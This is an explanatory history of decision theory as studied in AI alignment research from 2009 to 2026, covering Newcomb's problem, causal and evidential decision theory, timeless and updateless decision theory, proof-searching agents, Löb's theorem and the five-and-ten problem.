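# How alignment researchers' views on logical counterfactuals and decision theory changed, 2009 to 2026

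## Newcomb's problem and the question of what an agent could have done

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts, given what it believes and wants. To compare acts, the agent needs a view of what would happen under each one, including those it doesn't take. A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a logical fact that could not have been otherwise, such as the output of a fixed computer program, were different. Philosophers also call it a counterpossible. Starting in 2009, a small group of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, set out to build decision theories for reasoning programs, which other programs might inspect or copy. They found that they needed logical counterfactuals, and that nobody had a satisfactory account of when one is true.

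The debate that alignment researchers joined began in 1960, when the physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle about a predictor. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend, the mathematician David Kruskal, at what Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). Nozick published the puzzle in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), and philosophers have argued about it ever since.

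### One box or two

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes Newcomb's problem as follows. A player can take two boxes or only the second. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already predicted the player's choice and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the player would take only box B.

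| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to decide is to treat each act as a piece of news and ask how much money a player who heard that news should expect. News of taking one box makes it 99% likely that the box is full:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

News of taking both makes it 99% likely that the box is empty:

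0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the player should take one box, by a wide margin.

The argument for taking both boxes is that nothing the player does now can change what is in box B. Let p be the probability that box B is full. Taking only box B is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Taking both is worth more for every value of p, which is what decision theorists mean when they say that one act *dominates* another. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside box B and wants the player to do well. The player knows without asking that the friend will advise taking both boxes, whether box B is full or empty.

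One-boxers answer that they are the ones who get a million dollars. Two-boxers reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by upgrading a ticket. On their view, the one-boxers had a better pair of options and then gave up $1,000. The dispute remains unsettled. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

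### Two formulas, and two kinds of "if"

Each line of reasoning corresponds to a general theory. In both theories, the agent multiplies the utility U(o) of every possible outcome o by a probability, adds up the results for each act a, and takes the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability they use.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act:

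EDT value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) uses the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent were to perform the act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, build the theory on sentences of the form "if I were to do a, then o would happen". With an arrow for such a sentence, the formula is:

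CDT value of a = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs turns the same idea into a mechanical procedure. The agent draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, cuts every arrow that leads into its own act, sets the act to a, and recalculates only what lies downstream of the act. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the contents of box B, so p does not change.

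The formulas correspond to two kinds of "if" in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. In the first sentence, the speaker adds a supposition to everything already known and adjusts the rest to fit. In the second, the speaker imagines that history had gone differently and works out what would have followed.

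From here on, *conditional* means an "if" of the "didn't" kind and *counterfactual* means an "if" of the "hadn't" kind. An agent who reasons by conditionals can go wrong even in ordinary cases. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If a sensible person took the $1, she probably had a reason, perhaps because a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. CDT's defenders conclude that agents should use counterfactuals to decide what to do, but how well this guides an agent depends on its method for working them out.

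### A case against each theory

The standard objection to EDT is the *smoking lesion*. In an imaginary world smoking does no harm, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If she takes smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, then her evidential calculation is the one from Newcomb's problem with new labels: $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. She gives up a harmless pleasure and her chance of cancer stays exactly the same. An agent who follows CDT smokes. (Defenders of EDT reply that her craving has already given her the bad news, and even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, advise philosophers to abandon the example.)

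The standard case against CDT is a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical deterministic programs that each know the other is identical and must cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives both a utility of 2 and mutual defection gives both 1; if they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Because neither program's act causes the other's, a CDT agent assigns its copy a fixed probability p of cooperating. It values its own cooperation at 2p and its own defection at 2p + 1, so it defects. The copy reasons identically, and both get 1. The CDT calculation used the payoffs of 3 and 0, which were never available because identical programs cannot return different outputs. An EDT agent compares the 2 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection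 and cooperates.

Lewis, one of the philosophers who developed CDT, accepted the result. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) restates the dilemma so that each prisoner may take $1,000 and gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves the $1,000 alone. The other prisoner takes the place of the predictor. Lewis also calculated how accurate the predictor must be for the theories to disagree. With accuracy r, declining the $1,000 is worth r × $1,000,000 on the evidential calculation, and taking it is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two are equal at r = 0.5005, so the theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Lewis would take the $1,000 however alike the prisoners were.

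Most alignment researchers wanted an agent that takes one box and cooperates with its copy but still smokes. This combination can look unprincipled because the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem have the same arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by asking which contracts a CDT agent would sign. Before the predictor makes her prediction, the agent would sign a contract to take one box, because signing makes the million much more likely to be there. It would refuse a contract never to smoke, because signing wouldn't change whether it has the lesion. So the problems differ even by CDT's standards, since only Newcomb's problem involves a prediction based on a model of how the agent reasons.

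Yudkowsky and Soares propose imagining that the agent's decision procedure gives a different output everywhere it is computed, not just that one physical act changes. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. For both to show 3159 without being broken, the sum itself would need a different answer. Someone who imagines only one of them showing 3159, with the sum unchanged, is imagining a broken calculator, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a CDT agent makes this mistake about its twin.

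### Programs that can read their own source code

People rarely know the rule by which they decide, so they seldom run into this difficulty, but a program might run into it at once. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function from his inputs to his results, so he can look for the best input. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, which means that she is part of the world she reasons about and is trying to improve, and that other parts of it can model or copy her. Such an agent has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than its world, can reason about and alter itself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around it. Emmy has no function to maximise, because her action is itself a fact about the world and she takes only one.

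Consider the copies again. Call their shared program A(), and suppose that it returns D, for defect. That A() = D is then a mathematical fact like 6288 + 1048 = 7336, and a program with its own source code in hand could in principle prove it. Now the program asks what it would have got by returning C, for cooperate. In ordinary logic every answer to this question is correct:

1. A() = D, so "A() = C" is false.
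2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that A() = C.
3. Then "A() = C, or my utility is 0" is true, because an "or" needs only one true side.
4. By step 1 the left side is false, so the right side must hold: my utility is 0.

The same four steps prove that the utility is 2, or 3, or a billion. Anything follows from a contradiction, and logicians call this the principle of explosion. Their definition of "if X, then Y" has a similar effect. The sentence is false only when X is true and Y is false, so if X can never be true, the sentence can never be false. An agent that ranked its options by such sentences could rank cooperation anywhere.

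People don't treat all these sentences as equally good, which suggests that there is a real difference between them for a theory to capture. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science, the claim that P = NP, which says roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It seems right that the internet's encryption would fail if P equalled NP, and this would still seem right after someone proved that P does not equal NP.

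Philosophers' standard theories of counterfactuals do not capture it. In the most popular one, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in all the possible worlds closest to the actual one in which its first half holds. There is no possible world in which A() returns C, so every counterfactual that supposes it does is trivially true. Some philosophers, including Lewis and Timothy Williamson, accept this result for all *counterpossibles* (counterfactuals whose first half is impossible) and explain away the impression that some are false. Others add *impossible worlds* to the theory, and then have to say what makes one impossible world closer than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even those who think some counterpossibles are false disagree about whether this extends to the ones that contradict logic itself, which are the ones a program needs.

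CDT avoids the contradiction because Pearl's method severs the act from the code that produces it. But this leads to the broken calculator problem, in which the copy's act doesn't change when the agent's does. Soares and Fallenstein also object that the method needs a diagram in which the agent's act is a single node, and that node is hard to locate in a collection of transistors or in an agent that runs on several machines.

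EDT can fail when an agent is certain what it will do, even though the agent doesn't have to work out what would have happened otherwise. EDT's formula divides by P(a), the probability of the act. Once the program has proved that it will defect, the probability of cooperating is zero, and as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the conditional probability becomes 0/0. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT, the agent ignores any act with probability zero. An agent that is certain it will take $1 over $100 therefore takes the $1 without considering the $100.

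One obvious way out is for a program to put probabilities on its own output, which is uncertain until the program finishes computing it, even when the source code is available. Soares and Fallenstein thought a theory of this *logical uncertainty* might help, but no satisfactory one existed when they wrote. They were not even sure that questions about a program's other possible outputs are meaningful. Yudkowsky and Soares were more confident. They called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", arguing that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions.

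Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Others did not, including Wei Dai, whom Soares and Fallenstein credit, along with Yudkowsky, with the idea of varying the algorithm's output instead of the physical act. They wrote some papers, but they argued mostly in posts and comments on two linked forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Dai made his proposal in a LessWrong post. Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), a forum post on the problems of embedded choice, drew 45 comments, and both men answered readers in the thread. Another post, *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes that an agent pretend to forget facts about itself until more than one choice is consistent with what remains. Some two dozen later posts and comments link to it, the latest from March 2026.

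## 2009–2010: timeless and updateless decision theory

By the summer of 2009, Yudkowsky had for some time been telling LessWrong readers about an unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT). Dai gave up waiting for it and on 13 August posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which proposed a rival theory built from ideas on the forum and a few of his own. This theory later became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT). Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky published *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a list of starting ideas from which he thought a well-read person could reconstruct TDT.

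### An extra node in the causal graph

A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it is running, including when its copies or any predictor's simulation run the same computation.

Yudkowsky argued for this with a puzzle about causal graphs. Suppose a factory on Earth builds two calculators, sets both to work out 123 × 456, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. You inspected both completely before launch, but you haven't done the multiplication. If you see that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. Yet the usual rules for causal graphs imply that, once you know everything the two calculators have in common, seeing one display can't give you any more information about the other.

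So the graph must be missing a common cause. Yudkowsky took this cause to be the answer to 123 × 456, which you don't yet know, and gave it its own node with an arrow to each calculator. Evidence passes through this node as it would through any other. For example, if the transistors are slightly unreliable, and two calculators show 56,088 while a third shows 56,086, you will conclude that the third made an error.

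An agent that has read its own source code but hasn't finished deciding is similarly uncertain about its own output. TDT adds a node for that output and applies Pearl's surgery there, where CDT would apply it to the physical act:

TDT value of a = Σ P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of universe) × U(o)

In Newcomb's problem, the player's act and the predictor's act are both downstream of the new node. Setting the node to "one box" therefore fills box B, and the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion, the lesion is upstream of the node. The agent already knows that its utility function favours cigarettes, so it has learned about the lesion before it chooses, and it smokes.

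Instead of using surgery, an agent could try to infer what follows from each act. Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, a book on choice and determinism, had asked which facts such an agent should hold fixed. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), written in reply, shows what goes wrong if it holds nothing fixed. Suppose act 6 is worth 6 and act 7 is worth 7. After evaluating act 7, the agent turns to act 6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose act 6. I always choose the best act, and I know of one worth 7, so act 6 must be worth at least 7." The inference is valid, but the conclusion is false. Surgery blocks the inference because the agent revises only what depends on its output and draws no conclusions about why it would have produced that output.

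TDT's weak point is the construction of its causal graph. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general way to draw one when computations depend on each other, are imperfectly correlated, or reason about each other without running a full simulation. In philosophers' examples, the problem description supplies the causal structure. He still thought TDT improved on CDT as philosophers had presented it, with counterfactual probabilities arriving "as mana from heaven", and he expected it to solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen.

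A commenter on the list of ingredients found a case in which running TDT is a disadvantage. You submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against TDT agents. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the TDT agents know that you submitted a CDT program, but each assigns equal probability to facing your program or another TDT agent. Another TDT agent would make the same choice, so cooperating has an expected value of 2.5 and defecting has an expected value of 1. The TDT agents therefore cooperate, and your program defects and gets 6. If you had submitted a TDT program, everyone would have cooperated and you would have got 5.

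Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed success only where the other players respond to what you choose, and in this case they also respond to how your choice depends on theirs. He conceded that the dilemma was interesting. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), his later, longer write-up, made the similarly limited claim that CDT and EDT agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent "on a large class of problems".

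### The hitchhiker and the mugger

TDT does solve *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a problem Yudkowsky had described in July 2009 in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. You are dying of thirst in a desert when a driver pulls up. You are both entirely selfish. The driver is extremely good at reading faces and will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him $100 when you get there.

A CDT agent knows that once it reaches town it will have no reason to pay. It says "yes" anyway, and the driver sees that it is lying and leaves it to die. An EDT agent also dies, because once in town it would already know it had been rescued, and paying would be evidence only that it will be $100 poorer. A TDT agent standing at the cash machine reasons that if its computation had returned "don't pay", the driver would have left it in the desert. It pays because it recalculates everything that depends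 on its output, including things it has already seen happen. The driver can foresee this and gives the agent a ride.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a LessWrong post from that March, describes a harder case. Omega, an honest and nearly infallible predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. (Nesov's coin had the sides the other way round; these are Dai's.) Omega now tells you that the coin landed heads, and asks for the money. You will never meet Omega again. Before the toss, being someone who pays was worth

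0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses was worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs you $100.

A TDT agent pays the driver but refuses to pay the mugger. The hitchhiker's arrival in town depends on the hitchhiker's own decision, so intervening on the decision changes whether the hitchhiker arrives. The coin toss doesn't depend on anything the agent computes, so a TDT agent that has learned the coin landed heads holds that result fixed. Given heads, nobody receives $10,000 whatever the agent decides, so it gains nothing by paying.

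Yudkowsky thought paying was obviously right, because an agent that expected to meet such problems would rewrite itself to pay. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted to decide as if he didn't know how the coin had landed, then act on that decision even though he did know, but he couldn't formalize this.

CDT and EDT agents also refuse to pay, though both would have promised to if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, an EDT agent would promise at any time before it learns how the coin landed, while a CDT agent would promise only before Omega scans it, since a later promise can't affect the prediction. The article calls this reversal *dynamic inconsistency* and treats it as a safety problem, because a program that expects to disagree with its later self has a reason to rewrite itself, and rewriting is risky.

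Some people on the forum doubted that one should pay. One commenter invented "No-mega", who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you might meet either of them, paying is the better policy only while the chance of No-mega is below about a third (4,950 / 14,950). So the case for paying depends on how likely you thought each predictor was beforehand. A CDT or EDT agent can also reach the same answer as UDT if it suspects that it might be the copy inside Omega's simulation, because its answer may then be what earns the $10,000.

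### Dai's design

An agent that follows Dai's theory pays the mugger. Dai asked the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a bit string containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output string Y. To decide, it works out what would follow if S returned Y on input X rather than some other string Z.

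Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and one can easily trace the rest of that program's run from there. Dai called these effects the *computational consequences* of Y. The *logical consequences* are wider and include effects on programs that never call S. For example, a program might call a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same answers as S, or one that always returns the first bit of S's answer.

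For a choice to matter in the physical world, Dai treated the world as a program with S somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program the world is, so its designer gives it a list of candidates, and it decides as follows:

1. The agent has a list of world programs ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ that it cares about.
2. Each program has an execution history, a record of everything that happens when it runs. A utility function U scores whole lists of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩.
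3. When input X arrives, the agent considers every possible output Y. For each one, a subroutine that Dai called the "mathematical intuition" supplies a probability distribution P_Y over the lists of histories.
4. The agent returns the Y with the highest value of Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).

The agent uses X in these steps only to find the places where its answer makes a difference. It does not *update* on X, which would mean ruling out some world programs and rescaling the probabilities of the others.

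Dai used an urn to show that such an agent can learn, although it sounds as if it can't. The urn holds five red and five white balls. S must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores higher the closer its answer is to the actual result. Its first answer should be 1/2. If the first ball is red, S receives the history "red" as its input. S still cares about every order in which the balls could come out, but it never receives this input in the orders that begin with white, so its answer doesn't affect its score in them. The second ball is red in 4/9 of the orders that begin with red, so the best answer is 4/9, which is also what an agent that updated would say.

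The two kinds of agent part ways in the counterfactual mugging, which Dai wrote as a short program. The program takes the coin as its input and starts the AI's balance at $100. On heads, it runs S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S answers that it will pay. On tails, it doesn't ask S anything. It runs a second routine, Omega's predictor, to find out what S would have answered on heads, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would have paid. With a perfect predictor, the balances are:

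| What S returns on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is Nesov's $4,950. S has received the input "heads", but it still gives the tails run half the weight, because what it returns on "heads" affects that run too. So it pays. (It pays the hitchhiker's driver for the same reason.)

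Even if the predictor is imperfect, paying has the higher expected value as long as it makes a prediction of "pay" more likely by just over one percentage point. At exactly one point, the expected gain is half of $10,000 times 0.01, or $50, which equals the expected loss of half of the $100 paid on heads. S gets its estimate of this increase in probability from the mathematical intuition. If the intuition treated Omega's prediction as a fixed fact, the increase would be zero and S would refuse.

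Yudkowsky found UDT "even stranger" than his own theory. As he read it, the agent ignores every fact except which inputs it has received. It would still care about worlds it knew to be logically impossible, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3, if Omega were imagining a copy of it there.

### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai found a mistake in his own theory. In his example, Omega copies an agent and gives each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

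Copy 1 has to work out what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options are worth $10, so copy 1 may as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing. Dai had assumed that the best overall strategy would emerge if every copy chose its best output and allowed for the logical connections between the copies. In this case, neither assumption about the connection produces that strategy.

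His repair, UDT 1.1, puts the input aside at first. The agent compares complete *policies*, which specify an output for every input it might receive:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Both copies compare the same four policies and break the tie in the same way, say in favour of the third. Each then looks up its own number in that policy, so one returns A and the other returns B.

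*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) restated both versions formally. In UDT 1.0, the intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability of the histories E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. In UDT 1.1, it becomes M(f, E), where f is a whole policy, and the agent picks the f that maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E). The agent can choose f once, before any input arrives, and look up its answers from then on.

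The change matters even when there is no tie to break. In an example on LessWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and must choose between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT 1.0 agent that thinks its counterpart will probably take the $10 also takes the $10. UDT 1.1 compares policies and takes the $20 in both cases.

Dai had hoped that agents with different source code and preferences would reach fair outcomes by taking account of the logical connections between their decisions. But he thought that if these connections weren't enough to let an agent coordinate with its own copy, the general problem might have no solution based on them.

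### What the mathematical intuition had to do

UDT 1.1 still depends on the mathematical intuition, and Dai never said how it works. He called logical uncertainty an open problem and assumed for the time being that the agent had some way to form beliefs about the consequences of its outputs. In doing so, he assumed the logical counterfactual without defining it. He also left open how to translate what people care about into preferences over programs. In McAllister's formal version, the mathematical intuition M can be any function whose values are never negative and add up to 1 for each choice. With sensible values, the agent pays the mugger and takes one box, but with some other permitted values it does neither.

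An argument in the comments on Dai's post shows that the gap mattered in practice. Dai imagined two people who each design an AI. The AIs will play a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither can see the other's code. He thought the designers' decisions were logically independent, so each designer would want an AI that defects. Yudkowsky answered that the decisions were "extremely dependent", because both designers were working out what a smart person would do. He and Dai agreed that an agent should account for logical dependence, but neither had a way to calculate how much there was.

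Yudkowsky wanted to put a causal graph inside the intuition. Pearl's rules would then say how to revise the graph for each output, though producing the graph in the first place would still be, in his word, magic. Dai's formula doesn't require a graph. It requires only a probability distribution for each Y, and there are two natural ways to read that:

Evidential: P_Y(E) = P(E | S(X) = Y)

Counterfactual: P_Y(E) = P(S(X) = Y □→ E)

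On the evidential reading, the agent treats "S returns Y on input X" as evidence about mathematics and asks what else is likely to be true given that evidence. UDT 1.0 is then EDT without updating, which is how LessWrong's article presents it. McAllister's wording is closer to the other reading, because it describes M as giving the probability of the histories if the algorithm "were to return" Y. Dai seems to have favored the evidential reading. Soares, whom LessWrong quotes, later reported that Dai did not endorse the causal graphs in functional decision theory and still hoped for something closer to conditioning.

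But the evidential reading brings back the problem with acts 6 and 7. If an agent always picks the best act, then learning that it picked act 6 is evidence that act 6 was best. Dai's answer was that S never draws this inference, because it evaluates act 6 by replacing S with "return 6" in the world program and seeing what the program then does. This works when the program calls S directly, but if it calls a different subroutine that is equivalent to S, the agent must first discover the equivalence, and substitution alone doesn't show this.

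## 2010–2014: agents that choose by proving theorems

An agent like Dai's can use a proof to discover that another routine is equivalent to its own. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) described an agent that chooses entirely by searching for proofs about itself and its world.

### Proofs about one's own output

Slepnev's world is a program, world(), which calls another program, agent(), and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both, and neither uses any randomness. Newcomb's problem takes a few lines, in which 1 stands for taking only box B and 2 for taking both:

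```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    return box_b if agent() == 1 else box_a + box_b
```

The line that fills box B is the prediction, and the last line is the player's action. The agent looks for proofs in a formal system such as *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also express claims about programs and proofs, because both can be encoded as numbers.

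```
def agent():
    search every proof up to a fixed length
    whenever one proves "agent() = a → world() = u":
        record the pair (a, u)
    return the a from the pair with the highest u
```

In Newcomb's problem, anyone who reads world() can prove two things without even looking at the agent's code:

agent() = 1 → world() = 1,000,000

agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000

So the agent returns 1 and gets the million.

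The theorem about taking both boxes has a false premise, since the agent doesn't take both boxes. In ordinary logic a false premise implies anything, so "agent() = 2 → world() = 5,000,000" is equally true. The agent can't prove this in the obvious way, which is to show first that agent() is not 2. If it could show that, it could prove any payoff for taking both boxes, and it would take both boxes to get the largest. It would then have done something it had proved it wouldn't do, which can't happen if arithmetic is consistent. The theorem about taking one box is safe because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it.

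Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, applied this to the problem of hidden copies. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs agent2(), which always returns the same value as agent() but has quite different code. An agent that looks only for calls to agent() will treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes. An agent that can prove agent() = agent2() gets the same two theorems as before and takes one box. Nesov concluded that a problem description shouldn't list what depends on the agent, because the agent can work that out from the code. He called the approach ambient decision theory, which LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* defines as a variant of UDT with first-order logic in place of the mathematical intuition.

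If the world program contains only plain calls to the agent, Dai's substitution is simpler than proof search. When a reader asked what proof search added in such cases, Slepnev admitted that it wasn't much. He also called the scheme completely impractical. He had wanted to show that a program with perfect knowledge of itself could still compare acts it was never going to take.

### Löb's theorem

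Both the main failure of these agents and their main success depend on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write PA ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses the same claim inside PA. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true"), then PA can prove φ. Proving □φ → φ for every φ may seem a modest requirement, since it only rules out false sentences having proofs in PA. However, if PA met it, PA would prove every sentence, including 2 + 2 = 5.

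There is a short argument for it from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ.
2. Add "not φ" to PA's axioms. The enlarged system proves "not □φ", which means that PA has no proof of φ.
3. If PA has no proof of φ, then adding "not φ" to PA causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is inconsistent.
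5. So "not φ" contradicts PA, which means that PA proves φ.

*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (LaVictoire, 2015) explains that the theorem is relevant to any algorithm that considers its own output as part of the universe. Readers asked why MIRI studied agents that reason by deduction, when real AI systems mostly don't. LaVictoire answered that theorems about deterministic agents are easier to prove, and compared starting with these agents to "looking first under the streetlight before meandering farther into the darkness".

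### The five-and-ten problem

A comment on Slepnev's 2010 post showed how an agent of this kind might go wrong. In the example, act 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and act 2 yields 5, but the agent relies on an intuition that assigns 99% confidence to the statements "act 1 implies a utility of 1" and "act 2 implies a utility of 5". The agent therefore takes act 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first only because the agent did not take act 1, so an intuition can mislead the agent without being wrong. Slepnev's agent seemed to avoid this by requiring proof, but Benja Fallenstein pointed out that proofs could mislead it too.

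Slepnev's original agent has some protection, because it keeps searching and acts on the highest value it finds. But its limit on proof length is arbitrary, and the agent misses any useful proofs that are longer. In December 2011 he posted a version with no limit. It uses a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any program will ever stop, and so whether a search for a given proof would succeed.

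Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the failure for a simple agent with such an oracle. The agent, A(), can take $5 or $10, and U() returns the amount it takes. For each act, the agent tests possible utilities in a fixed order, records the first one for which a proof exists, and moves on to the next act. Suppose that it tests 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10. PA can then reason as follows:

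1. A() = 5 → U() = 5. This follows from the code of U.
2. Suppose □(A() = 5).
3. Then □(A() ≠ 10), because the agent returns only one output.
4. Then □(A() = 10 → U() = 0), because a false premise implies anything.
5. Then the agent records 0 for the $10, because 0 is the first value it tests.
6. It records 5 for the $5, by step 1. Since 5 is more than 0, A() = 5.
7. Steps 2 to 6 prove □(A() = 5) → A() = 5.
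8. By Löb's theorem, A() = 5.

So the agent takes the $5. It has made no logical error, since "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. Researchers call the proof of such a sentence a *spurious proof*. The argument depends on step 5, which requires the agent to know the order of its own search. If every agent could take that step for either act, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

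A spurious proof can also come from outside the agent. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), a separate program searches for a proof of the statement "taking act 1 gives 5, and doing anything else gives at most 5", although the other act really gives 10. The program passes any proof it finds to the agent, which checks the proof before acting on it. If the statement has a proof, the program will find it, the agent will take act 1, and the statement will be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. The proof is valid, so the agent takes act 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

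Slepnev thought a designer might build such a program by accident. If U() runs a long calculation before it returns the 10, a genuine proof that the $10 is better has to follow the whole calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, so a program that favours short proofs might find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose the right action for the wrong reason.

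### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a remedy, the *chicken rule*, and Slepnev's oracle agent used it:

```
def A():
    for each act a:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each act a:
        find a u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the act with the highest u
```

If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. The five-and-ten argument therefore fails at step 6. By step 3, PA has proved that the agent won't take the $10, so the agent takes the $10, and the conclusion that it takes the $5 no longer follows.

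The rule also guarantees that the agent finds only one utility for each act, as long as PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths. Suppose PA proved both "A() = 10 → U() = 10" and "A() = 10 → U() = 0". Since U() can't be both, PA could prove A() ≠ 10. The rule would then make the agent take the $10, so PA would have proved something false, which a sound theory can't do. The only provable utility for taking the $10 is therefore the one in U's code, and the agent takes the $10.

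Someone who assumes that PA is sound can therefore predict what the agent will do, but the agent can't make the same prediction, because PA can't prove its own soundness.

Benson-Tilsen lists several drawbacks. The agent seems to deliberately undermine its own self-knowledge, and nobody had shown that it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any action that has probability zero, but in the framework available at the time, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

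Benson-Tilsen nevertheless proved that agents of this simple kind have no alternative to playing chicken. The act such an agent takes depends only on the true utility of each act and the first value the agent tests for it. In the five-and-ten problem, leaving ties aside, the agent takes the $5 whenever the first value it tests for the $10 is lower than both $5 and the first value it tests for the $5. Only a search that starts with the highest possible utility for every act guarantees the best act in every world. An agent that searches in this order plays chicken without a separate rule, because a proof that it won't take an act would also prove that the act has the best possible result.

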